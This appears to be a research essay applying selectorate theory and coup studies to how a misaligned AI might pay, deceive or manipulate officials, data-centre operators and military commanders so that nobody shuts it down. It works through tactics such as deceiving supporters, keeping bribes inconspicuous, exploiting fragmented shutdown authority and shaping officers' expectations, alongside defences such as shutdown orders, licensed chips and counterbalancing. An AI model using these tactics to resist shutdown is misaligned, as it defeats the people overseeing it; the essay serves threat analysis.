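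Clarke and Stone then repeated the book's main calculations with democracy properly included. Of 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too large.

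One of the reversals bears fairly directly on the price of loyalty. According to the theory, leaders with small coalitions can survive while spending less of what they collect. The book tested this with government spending as a share of the economy and found that larger coalitions were associated with more spending. In the corrected calculation, on 2,373 observations, they were associated with less. This removes the evidence that seemed to support the formula but doesn't refute it, because total public spending only loosely measures what a ruler pays her supporters.

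Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, conceded the point about method in their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), and ran new tests without the faulty step. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. These results substantially restore support for the claim that small coalitions go with private goods.

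The evidence for the claim about replaceable supporters is weaker. Clarke and Stone noted that W and W/S were almost the same variable in the book's data, with a correlation of 0.99. With data like these, researchers can't tell whether loyalty is cheap because the coalition is small or because its members are easy to replace. When Clarke and Stone tried another measure of W/S, two results supported the theory, ten went significantly against it and 17 were inconclusive. The lesson from the numerical example therefore rests mainly on the model's logic.

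Arena and Nicoletti (2014) also dispute part of that logic in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*. They argue that the prediction about public goods depends on a few modelling choices that the theory's own assumptions don't justify. With simpler choices, leaders who need many supporters might rely on club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude outsiders. They still think the size of the winning coalition matters, and want to revise the theory rather than drop it.

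### How well it describes autocracies

Some of the sharpest criticism of selectorate theory comes from specialists on autocracy, which matters here because an AI that courts a small circle resembles an autocrat more than an elected leader. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. They doubt that the selectorate and winning coalition mean much in countries where formal rules for changing the ruler don't exist or don't matter. They also consider the theory's measurements flawed and its assumptions too restrictive.

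The same two political scientists, Gallagher and Hanson, give the argument in more detail in an earlier chapter, *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013). They observe that the theory predicts something like North Korea wherever a narrow elite rules. Yet China and Vietnam have combined one-party rule with fast growth and large reductions in poverty, and the capitalist economies of East Asia had earlier grown quickly under narrow elites.

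Gallagher and Hanson trace the failure partly to an assumption that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things. By making this assumption, they write, the model "assumes away politics itself". If tastes are identical, only the number of supporters matters. But a ruler whose ten essential supporters own factories may build ports and schools, while one whose ten own mines may build nothing.

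Gallagher and Hanson also object that people outside the selectorate can do little in the original model except work less when taxes are high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added the threat of revolution in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. Leaders in this version respond either by suppressing freedoms that help people organise or by offering more public goods, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. Gallagher and Hanson reply that the new version treats roads, schools and free speech as a single quantity. It still can't represent a ruler who builds roads but jails protesters, as several in East Asia have done.

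### Newer estimates of coalition size

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since produced new estimates of W, and some results appear in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), the transcript of a talk they gave at Harvard. In comparisons that allow for fixed differences between countries and between years, larger coalitions again go with more total rewards, more public goods and a smaller share of private ones. Corruption falls steeply as coalitions grow, except in some oil states.

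Selectorate theorists now accept that coalition size has no significant effect on a country's average growth rate, but they find that it affects how much growth varies. Countries with small coalitions have both very fast and very slow growth, especially when the leader changes, while those with large coalitions grow steadily. This partly accommodates the East Asian cases, but it doesn't explain which small coalitions will produce growth.

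The talk also includes forecasts, based on data one to two years old, of which leaders were paying their supporters too little. The calculations identified Ukraine for 2019, the year Volodymyr Zelensky came to power, and Belarus for 2021. These results are encouraging, but a few countries chosen by the theory's authors can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. Bueno de Mesquita also introduced the regressions as "quick and dirty".

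The original model assumes that a new leader learns immediately whom to trust. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, drops that assumption and finds that the longer leaders are in power, the fewer benefits they provide in total and the larger the private share of those benefits. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation in the talk is that supporters who have survived several reshuffles accept less because they expect to survive the next one.

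Bormann and Hug measure the same concepts quite differently in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, using the population shares of ethnic groups and each group's access to power. A winning coalition on that measure can contain millions of people, so results about such coalitions are of little use for working out how to keep ten particular people content.

### An AI that nobody selects

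Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply the theory to companies as well as governments, with shareholders as the selectorate. An AI, however, isn't a candidate for a leadership position. No published model seems to extend the theory to a misaligned AI, so applying it to one is an inference, and several parts of the model have to change.

The first difficulty in applying the formula to an AI is the selectorate. W/S stands for the chance that a defecting supporter will be rewarded again under the next leader. For an AI, this becomes the chance that someone who helps to shut it down will receive similar benefits from whatever replaces it. If only one official can approve new data centres, the next AI, or the company that owns it, will need him just as much. If he puts his chance of being rewarded again at 90 per cent and d is 0.9, the formula sets his price at 53 per cent of the budget. If he is certain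 of being rewarded again, his price is the whole budget. A junior official whom his minister could easily replace would cost far less.

The formula also assumes a rival who can spend as much as the leader, because both bid with the same treasury. An AI may face no such rival. If nobody offers an official anything for shutting the AI down, a small benefit might be enough to make him leave it running, and the cost could be well below 10 per cent. If there is a rival, such as a competing company or the American government in the story about competing AIs, it bids with its own resources. The price rises and falls with those resources, so a rival with half the AI's budget would halve the price.

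A leader in the model survives until her opponents unite behind somebody else, but people can switch off an AI without agreeing on a successor, which makes the AI's task harder. If each of several veto players can stop it alone, a rival can offer its entire budget to one of them instead of dividing it among a coalition. With d at 0.9 and a one per cent chance of later rewards, the AI would then have to pay every veto player just over a tenth of its own budget, so it could afford nine of them but not ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a human leader who could fall without a successor would recruit more supporters than she needs, so that one defection would not be fatal. Extra supporters would not help the AI here, because any one veto player could still stop it.

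These prices assume that people know what they are being paid for. An official who approves a step towards takeover, believing it is routine, may ask for almost nothing. Deception can therefore lower the price of support far more than making supporters replaceable can, but only until they discover it.

An AI that wants to pass for a useful tool also has to limit its rewards to amounts that look ordinary. In the Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita says that supporters who receive more than they should need will wonder why, and that if the overpayment continues they can expect a purge. An official offered a fortune for a routine approval would have similar grounds for suspicion.

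An AI may also have less reason to prefer private goods. Gallagher and Hanson note the model's assumption that the cost of private goods rises in proportion to the number of people who receive them. This holds for money but much less for advice from software, which may cost little more to provide to a thousand officials than to ten. An AI could therefore reward a large group of supporters and still exclude everyone else, which is closer to Arena and Nicoletti's club goods than to a small coalition sharing bribes.

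The AI could also exploit the differences in taste that the selectorate model leaves out. The traded favours in AI 2027 do this, and would cost less than paying every politician in cash. But tastes can also work against the AI. It could not bribe a committee member who cares more about safety than about anything it can offer, however few members there were and however replaceable the others were.

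The theory's most basic premise may eventually fail for an AI. *Selectorate Theory*, an introduction on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, starts from the idea that no leader can rule alone. An AI that could run and defend its own data centres would need fewer people each year, but according to the formula, the total it paid them would not fall gradually with their number. Even one essential person who was easily replaced would cost about 10 per cent of the budget, because a rival could offer him all of it, and this cost would disappear only when the AI needed nobody.

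## Who could stop an AI, and how automation reduces their number

How much an AI must give its essential supporters to keep them content depends on who they are, which changes as more people use the AI. A company testing a new system on its own computers can usually turn it off without asking anyone. Once banks, hospitals and armies use the system, many more people have some control over it, but few of them could shut it down alone. If machines eventually do the fighting, building and repairs, the AI may hardly need people at all.

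The table lists who could stop an AI at each of these stages. Some can halt only part of its work. The times are rough estimates, since few of these people have ever had to stop an AI.

| Stage | Who | What they can stop | How fast | Who or what can replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before wide deployment | Developer's leadership | Training, release and every copy on the company's servers | Hours | The board or the owners |
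| Before wide deployment | Security staff | Suspicious activity, accounts and network access | Minutes, once they notice it | Management, or AI monitors |
| Before wide deployment | Overseers, such as a board or safety committee | Release or continued use | Days to months | Whoever appoints them |
| During integration | Head of government and ministers | Legal use in their country | A day for an order, longer to enforce it | Voters, party or legislature |
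| During integration | Military command | Use in weapons and planning | Hours for one system, months if the forces rely on it | Head of state, later automated command |
| During integration | Data-centre operators | Everything running in their building | Minutes | The owner, or another data centre |
| During integration | Electricity suppliers | Computers without their own generators | Minutes to days | On-site power or another supplier |
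| During integration | Chip makers | Expansion and repairs, but not chips already running | Months to years | Very few other firms |
| After robots can fight and build | People holding off-switches | Machines that have such a switch | Seconds, if it works | Machines without one |
| After robots can fight and build | Foreign states | Expansion abroad, or data centres if they attack | Hours to years | Nobody within the AI's home country |

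### Before wide deployment

While a system runs only on its developer's servers, the company's executives can stop nearly everything it does. They can also act fast, as an episode described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) shows. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic disputed the order but complied, and full access returned on 1 July.

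The government needed Anthropic to carry out its order to withdraw the models, but Anthropic could have withdrawn them without an order. At this stage, an AI would therefore gain more from keeping executives happy than from keeping ministers happy.

Security staff can act even faster, but they have to notice the problem first. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Rewarding OpenAI's staff would not have influenced Hugging Face's team.

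Overseers are slower, and Perez finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain no procedure for halting a model that is already running. The policies do provide for delaying or withholding a model.

### More people with partial control

Perez identifies at least six places where people can interrupt a running AI agent: the model, its connections to tools and other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and no single interruption stops everything. If the model's provider stops it from producing new output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If a customer cuts off one tool, the program may find another.

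If each of several people can stop an AI alone, the AI has to satisfy all of them. If they can stop it only by acting together, it has to satisfy just one. Suppose the AI runs in three data centres and a shutdown works only if all three operators act. If each would act 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would act only about 73 per cent of the time. The AI may therefore find many people with partial control easier to deal with than a few with complete control.

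A government could solve this by ordering all three operators to act at once, but few have clear power to do so. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but gives no public authority the power to press it. South Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. No rule in force in the survey covers the chips or the power supply. In the United States, a bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

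Stopping an AI also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an operator can unplug a whole data centre, but this also cuts off any other important computing in the building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as fairly straightforward while the AI runs only in data centres, but says that finding it could be "effectively impossible" once it has spread elsewhere.

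Many of the people in the table might leave an AI running even without a reward, so the AI may not need to offer them one. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI systems. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system, often because those present lacked the authority or the technical means. Even people with both may do nothing. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to.

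### Why human staff are a check on rulers

Rulers depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order, work slowly or tell a journalist. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that reluctance to obey illegal orders has often restrained leaders who had enough formal authority to do as they liked. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar made the same point about large companies, which have needed thousands of people who could say no.

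AI systems could do this work without the same reluctance. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about using them at first, but to automate quickly under pressure from competition with other countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar prediction, because commanders who reject faster and possibly cheaper machines may look irresponsible. It also asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has mattered in the history of nuclear weapons.

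Developers could in principle train machines to refuse illegal orders. But according to Forethought, commanders may not trust a machine to decide what is legal, especially in a constitutional crisis where courts and ministers disagree. Heads of state also have a plausible reason to demand obedience, because they often formally command the armed forces.

Reversing automation may also be politically difficult. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people first command drone fleets remotely and then hand over almost all control to AI. Leaders who want to loosen their automated defence policies find this hard in practice, and doing so makes them look weak to their own voters.

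### Which risks remain when the AI acts for itself

Forethought names three things that make a coup by a small group more likely. The first, which it calls singular loyalty, is that AI systems openly obey one person above everyone else. This applies only indirectly to takeover by a misaligned AI, because few people would knowingly install systems that obeyed one. A president who replaced officials with obedient AI systems would reduce the number of people a misaligned AI had to satisfy, perhaps to the president alone. But if those systems really were loyal to the president, they might resist the misaligned AI on his behalf.

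The idea of secret loyalties applies much more directly to AI takeover. In Forethought's version, an executive tells his AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on until such systems reach the military. A misaligned AI that does AI research could pass on its own goals in the same way without being told to, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Forethought recommends that independent experts audit AI systems for hidden objectives, which could also detect a misaligned AI. In a human plot, investigators can also look for the person who gave the instructions, but with a misaligned AI there may be no such person.

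The third risk is exclusive access, in which a few people have far better AI than anyone else and can outwit those who might oppose them. If the AI acts for itself, the risk depends instead on whether anyone has another AI strong enough to detect and oppose it. Forethought wants developers to share their best systems with legislators, auditors and other independent groups. That would restrain a human plotter, but if the shared system is the misaligned one, sharing gives it more influential users. Buying military AI from several independent developers should help in both cases, as long as their systems don't cooperate.

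Some of Forethought's other proposals would keep people able to refuse even in an automated army. One is a remote off-switch that works whatever the AI has learned. Another would give junior officers command of small groups of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to go through those officers to direct a large force.

### When elites no longer need soldiers and workers

A single conscript or factory worker can't stop an AI, but rulers have often needed many of both. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on the origins of democracy and concludes that this need gave elites practical reasons to let ordinary people vote. Governments found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights, and Europe passed most of its universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industrialists came to depend on educated workers. Economic growth also often narrowed the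 gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth.

Automation could weaken all three reasons. In von Knebel's economic pathway, growing inequality gives elites more to lose from democracy just as they stop needing most people's labour. In the military pathway, machines replace mass armies and make revolts easier to suppress. Rulers might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and such regimes could be popular and stable.

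The history is less certain than this summary suggests. Von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is recent, that many of the samples are small, and that other factors could explain the results. The review also gives reasons to expect slower change, since drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon and AI development still needs scarce human talent. If autonomous weapons became cheap enough for rebels to acquire, rulers might again have a reason to appease the public.

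Von Knebel writes about human rulers, so the effect on a misaligned AI's prospects is indirect. An elite that no longer depends on soldiers and workers can accept the AI's rewards with less fear of a strike or a mutiny. Hadshar also expects that AI could bring capital owners enormous returns. That would make many members of today's elites richer and less inclined to resist, without anyone deliberately buying them off.

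Von Knebel suggests that military AI could make coups less likely, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that automated armies could make them more likely. Both may be right in different circumstances. A dictator whose machines obey only him has less to fear from his generals, but anyone who takes control of those machines doesn't need to persuade any soldiers. In either case, an AI would have fewer officers to satisfy.

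Even if fewer people hold power, humanity has not necessarily lost control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control also has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Automation also creates some new means of correction.

### Errors, repairs and foreign governments

Machines may be poor substitutes for the people who keep a regime in power. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that surveillance systems force rulers to choose between punishing innocent people and missing opponents. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If checking each alert took an officer an hour, a single scan would occupy five officers for a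 year.

Officials and citizens also make the data worse. In 2022, local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Citizens learn which words and movements attract attention and avoid them, so a system trained on past behaviour soon becomes outdated.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can't remove this dilemma. It could still make it much smaller, since a system that judged 99.99 per cent of people correctly would flag only about 100 innocent people in the same scan. An AI that relies on a small elite also has less need to search a whole population for unknown opponents. It would mostly have to watch a few hundred people it already knows by name, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at tracking known individuals.

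One account of Iran suggests how much regimes still need armed men. Street cameras did not prevent huge protests there in January 2026. The government survived because its forces and foreign militias fired on the crowds, and they may have killed more than 30,000 people. This is good evidence that security forces were indispensable in 2026, but we can infer little from it about a regime whose machines could do the shooting.

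Automation also gives new power to people who maintain the machines. An army of drones needs chips, electricity and repairs, and a few engineers who understand a chip factory could be harder to replace than a battalion. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists power generation and distribution among the infrastructure an AI would need to operate worldwide. But it warns that part of this infrastructure could be enough for an AI to survive in one region, so a strike by technicians might contain the AI without ending the danger.

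People could strengthen this kind of control. Perez cites proposals for chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renewed a licence. Either could then stop an AI by withholding renewal, so the AI would need active support each time a licence expired, rather than just acquiescence as with ordinary chips.

Foreign governments are harder still for an AI to replace. A bargain with one country's ministers and generals doesn't bind other countries, which may be able to withhold chips or attack data centres. Forethought notes that outsiders could prevent a coup leader who controlled only one state from making his rule permanent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries should insist that their adversaries keep human control of their weapons. But attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous, and foreign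 leaders can accept an AI's offers too. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, more than a dozen governments take in the AI that the US government is trying to shut down.

### Paying people until machines replace them

An AI has to reward technicians, officials and soldiers for as long as it depends on them. Suppose it needs 1,000 people and gives each of them benefits worth $1 million at the start of every year, for a total of $1 billion a year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, three years of payments cost $2.71 billion in today's money, while paying indefinitely costs $10 billion. An AI that expects to replace all 1,000 people after three years therefore expects to pay nearly three quarters less than one that expects to need them indefinitely.

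The AI could also use the saving to pay more. With $10 billion, it could pay each person about $3.7 million a year for three years. A human patron with the same budget who expected to need them indefinitely could afford only $1 million a year. The higher offer would appeal to anyone who did not foresee being replaced.

On these figures, replacing people with machines would save the AI money only if the machines cost less than $7.29 billion in total, or about $7.3 million per job. A misaligned AI might pay more than that, because machines under its control would not refuse its orders or expose it.

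The advantage shrinks quickly if replacement is delayed. If it takes ten years instead of three, the payments cost $6.5 billion, almost two thirds as much as paying indefinitely. Some people would also be needed for longer than others. An AI might be able to do without a general after three years but still need the engineers who keep its chip factories running. Those engineers could then demand much more than $1 million a year.

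## What coup research says about gaining the armed forces' acquiescence

An AI would have particular reason to worry about military commanders, because they could overrule ministers and executives by force. Most of what political scientists know about winning over commanders comes from coups, which happen often enough to study statistically. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, about half, succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

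Success rates were similar across the regions with many attempts, from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became rarer, but 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 attempts since 1950. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reports that 11 military takeovers succeeded and five failed in Africa between 2020 and December 2025. Another attempt failed in Niger on 29 August 2026. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added it to their data and expect substantial revisions soon, so the exact totals will change.

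These counts leave out plots that never became attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. Many plotters presumably give up when they see they would lose, so a typical plot's chance of success is much lower than one in two. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) uses African data that include reported plots. From 1960 to 2001 there were 145 plots that never became attempts, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. So 43 per cent of attempts succeeded, but only about a quarter of all reported plots did. These figures still leave out plots that nobody discovered.

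### Most units only have to stay out

Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups in the 1960s, described a coup as carried out by one part of the state apparatus. That part can take over the state only if the rest lets it, which is how the coups Forethought mentions could succeed with just a few battalions.

A coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 shows how few people may take an active part. Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, by a scholar who maintains a dataset of coups, describes a dozen or so plotters who seized the national television station and broadcast from it, occupied a military camp, and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, deployed troops against the plotters. Any officers still undecided concluded that the government would win. The authorities arrested only 14 people.

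Officers can also make a coup fail by staying out of it. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power and failed because he could not gain support throughout the military. Inaction helps whichever side, the plotters or the government, can win without further help.

### Why officers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how undecided officers choose sides by treating a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer may prefer one government to another, but he has a stronger interest in avoiding the losing side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the spot can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, although a wrong guess is extremely dangerous.

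The table gives invented payoffs for an officer who prefers the present government. Losing could mean prison or death, so it counts for much more than anything he might win.

| The officer's choice | If the government survives | If the plotters win |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for the government | 4 | −10 |
| Stay in barracks | 0 | 0 |
| Join the plotters | −10 | 1 |

If p is the officer's estimate of the plotters' chance of victory, fighting for the government is worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p, and joining the plotters is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. He will fight for the government if p is below about 29 per cent and join the plotters if it is above about 91 per cent. He does best by staying in barracks if p is between those values. An officer who doesn't want a coup may therefore let one happen simply because he is unsure who will win.

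The same numbers can be used to calculate the price of his acquiescence. Suppose he thinks the plotters have a 20 per cent chance, so fighting for the government is worth 1.2 to him. The plotters could keep him in barracks by paying slightly more than 1.2 in advance, provided he could keep the money whatever happened. To make him join, they would have to pay more than 9. If they could pay him only after winning, the price of keeping him out would rise from 1.2 to 6, because he expects them to win only one time in five.

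An officer would stay in barracks without being paid if the plotters could convince him that their chance of success was 30 per cent instead of 20.

An officer's estimate of whether a coup will succeed depends on what he thinks other officers will do, which makes expectations self-fulfilling. Suppose ten officers command all the units that matter. If they all expect the plotters to fail, all ten fight for the government and the plotters do fail. If the same ten, with the same preferences, all expect the plotters to win, nobody defends the government and it falls.

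Governments can change this calculation by punishing officers who do nothing. If the officer faced a penalty of 5 for staying in barracks when the government survived, he would fight for the government as long as he thought the plotters had less than a 47 per cent chance of success, up from 29 per cent without the penalty.

### Why rank and a television station may not be enough

Singh tested his theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win. Sutton, a strategic analyst who reviewed Singh's book, rates its data highly and thinks the interviews in Ghana are valuable even to readers who reject the theory.

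The correlation is hard to interpret, however, because plotters with the strongest units usually find it easier to look like winners. Their apparent control may partly reflect real strength. The attempt in Benin suggests that looking like the winner is not always enough. The plotters had the television station and the two senior generals, but foreign aircraft and troops gave undecided officers better evidence of who would win.

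High rank should help plotters but does not guarantee success. A defence minister can reach the whole army through ordinary orders, while a captain has to convince strangers. The leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, yet they removed President Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne count this as a failure.

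Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, denounced the plotters while standing on a tank in Moscow, and Soviet television showed him that evening. Any officer who watched learned that the plotters had failed to silence their main rival, and knew that other officers had probably seen the same pictures. Singh's theory explains well why such senior plotters could lose without being defeated in battle, though many soldiers were also unwilling to attack the crowds around Yeltsin.

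Collier and Hoeffler note that colonels, majors and captains have all launched coups. Officers at these ranks have a stronger reason to seize a television station because they cannot give orders to the whole army. The Council on Foreign Relations advises American officials to expect a contest over information during a coup, since perceptions can drive the outcome. It also warns that AI now helps produce and spread false information.

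### Whether money keeps soldiers loyal

Other researchers argue that soldiers act against a government because it pays them badly, sends them to fight without enough ammunition or gives the good jobs to others. Such grievances don't always lead to a coup. Nepalese police, for example, revolted against their officers over inferior food rations, but Powell and Thyne call this a mutiny rather than a coup because nobody challenged the prime minister.

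Both explanations can be true, since grievances may explain why some officers start a coup and expectations about who will win may explain why others let it succeed. Grievances also affect the officers who have to choose sides. Suppose a neglected officer would gain only 1, instead of 4, from fighting for a government that survived. He would then stop defending it once he thought the plotters had a 9 per cent chance of winning, instead of 29 per cent. Good treatment can therefore keep officers defending the government when a coup seems more likely to succeed.

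If this is right, governments that spend little on their armed forces should face more coups. Econlib (2016) describes a study by the economist Gabriel Leon that finds this pattern in 153 countries between 1963 and 1999. Coup attempts, including those that failed, were more likely when military spending was relatively low as a share of the economy.

Comparisons of military spending and coup risk can easily mislead, because a government that fears a coup may give its army more money. Large budgets will then appear alongside a high risk of coups, and the money may look useless even where it has prevented coups.

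In *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, Bove and Nisticò compared countries after a coup with artificial comparison groups and found that defence took a much larger share of the economy after successful coups. Where spending stayed the same or fell, the coup had often led to democracy. Leon compared successful coups with failed ones, reasoning that the outcome depends partly on luck, and found that spending rose more after successful coups, by roughly one percentage point of GDP. He concluded that soldiers may stage coups to get more funding.

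Spending more on the army can also make it more dangerous to the ruler. *Soldiers or Politicians?* (Leon 2014) presents a model in which higher military spending improves a country's chances in war but, where institutions are weak, also makes coups more likely to succeed.

### Armies that charge for protection

Collier and Hoeffler study how coup risk and military spending affect each other. In their model, a government normally responds to a higher risk of a coup by spending less on its army, because a larger army has more officers who might attempt one. But the officers can also run a kind of protection racket, in which a coup becomes more likely if the government doesn't raise the military budget.

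An example with invented figures shows when such a threat is worth making. Suppose a coup would cost a ruler the equivalent of $10 billion, the risk is 2 per cent a year and the officers threaten to raise it to 3 per cent. The ruler would pay up to $100 million a year to avoid the extra risk. In a less stable country, where the same officers could raise the risk from 10 to 15 per cent, he would pay up to $500 million. If the officers value the danger of being purged for making the threat at $200 million, they will make it only in the less stable country. (The full model also allows for the extra risk that comes from a larger army.)

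The evidence broadly fits this pattern. Collier and Hoeffler found that, worldwide, a higher coup risk went with lower military spending up to a risk of about 9 per cent a year, and with higher spending above that. The average country's risk was 1.57 per cent. In Africa, where the risk was much higher, governments responded by spending more.

Collier and Hoeffler also found that higher military spending significantly reduced the risk of a successful coup in Africa. It had a weaker effect on plots and attempts. They take this to mean that money buys off the most dangerous officers but leaves lesser discontent in place. Worldwide, they found no significant effect of spending on coup risk.

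This last result doesn't necessarily contradict Leon's, because the two studies measure different things. Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide data include only successful coups, whereas Leon also counts failed ones and allows for lasting differences between countries. Collier and Hoeffler also have to assume that some influences on a country's military budget, such as its neighbours' military spending, affect its coup risk only through that budget. This may not hold if a hostile neighbour also makes officers impatient with their government.

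The African results are probably less relevant to an AI, because the leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that a country's coup risk falls by about 26 per cent when its income per person doubles. Democracies and full autocracies also face about half the risk of regimes in between. There is little evidence that larger military budgets make a government safer in countries with a low coup risk.

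Budgets also don't show what effect a personal reward would have. Military spending includes fuel, weapons and the wages of thousands of people, so a general who wants a private fortune may gain little from an increase. The studies provide much more evidence about keeping an army contented than about satisfying the few commanders an AI would need.

### Forces that watch one another

Rulers often protect themselves by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed bodies under separate commands so that none can seize power alone. A president might have an army, a presidential guard and an armed police force that report to him separately. Plotters who win over the army still have to deal with the guard. Army officers must also guess what the guard will do, which makes it harder for everyone to expect the plotters to win.

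Collier and Hoeffler consider whether parallel forces could explain why African governments spend more on their militaries when they fear a coup. Extra soldiers might make a coup less likely if their officers found it harder to coordinate. Collier and Hoeffler reject this explanation because governments elsewhere usually respond to the risk by cutting military spending, but they didn't test whether parallel forces prevent coups.

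Counterbalancing can also create new dangers. In Niger, the president had a guard separate from the regular army, but its longtime commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew him in July 2023. After the coup, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, the guard received the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units kept losing men to jihadist groups near the borders.

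On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani in the capital for several hours. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes this as an apparent attempt to seize power. The government regained control only with help from Russian forces stationed nearby. Most accounts trace the revolt to anger among front-line soldiers, but these accounts are early and the soldiers' motives remain uncertain. If the accounts are right, Tchiani's favours to one force helped turn another against him.

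A ruler can't easily remove this kind of anger by rewarding or replacing generals. He can dismiss known plotters more easily than a battalion that is holding the front line. Rewarding a commander also doesn't supply his soldiers with the ammunition they lack.

### What an AI would gain from controlling expectations

An AI that is already in use resembles a sitting government more than a group of plotters in that it keeps running unless people act against it. It therefore benefits when people are unsure what to do. Suppose a minister wants the army to help close data centres that the AI controls. An officer who expects other units to hesitate may hesitate too, especially if he thinks the minister will soon be out of office. The AI could then keep running without any officer actively supporting it.

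An AI might therefore gain more from a reputation for being impossible to remove than from paying commanders. If it carried their messages, summarised their intelligence reports or advised each of them privately, it could also influence what each expected the others to do. Agent-5 could do this in AI 2027, because leading politicians and commanders all consult it. Coup studies don't test this situation, but they suggest that an AI controlling military communications would be more dangerous than one that could only offer money.

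The people trying to stop an AI can also influence expectations. When a recognised authority gives a public order, every officer learns what to do and knows that the others have received the same order. Officers who can reach one another without the AI can check whether the others intend to obey. Penalties for ignoring a lawful shutdown order would help for the same reason that punishing idle officers helps a government against a coup. However, the failure in Moscow suggests that orders from the top are much less effective when another leader publicly contradicts them and remains free.

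Where several armed forces report separately to the head of government, an arrangement known as counterbalancing, an AI would need the acquiescence of each one. Winning over the army's commanders would do little for it if an independent guard could still cut off its electricity. Counterbalancing protects much less if the same AI advises every force, because that AI can coordinate the forces more easily than their own commanders can. Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several independent developers would extend counterbalancing to the AI systems themselves.

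In AI 2027, Agent-5 promises weapons to a military leadership that the story treats as a single body. In practice, an air force that received the best systems first might annoy the army, as the favoured guard in Niger apparently annoyed the regular troops. An AI could avoid some of this by giving every service the same software, which would be easy to copy. But it could not give every service the largest budget or the most important role in a war. It would also have to think about junior officers and ordinary soldiers, who might not share the benefits their generals received.

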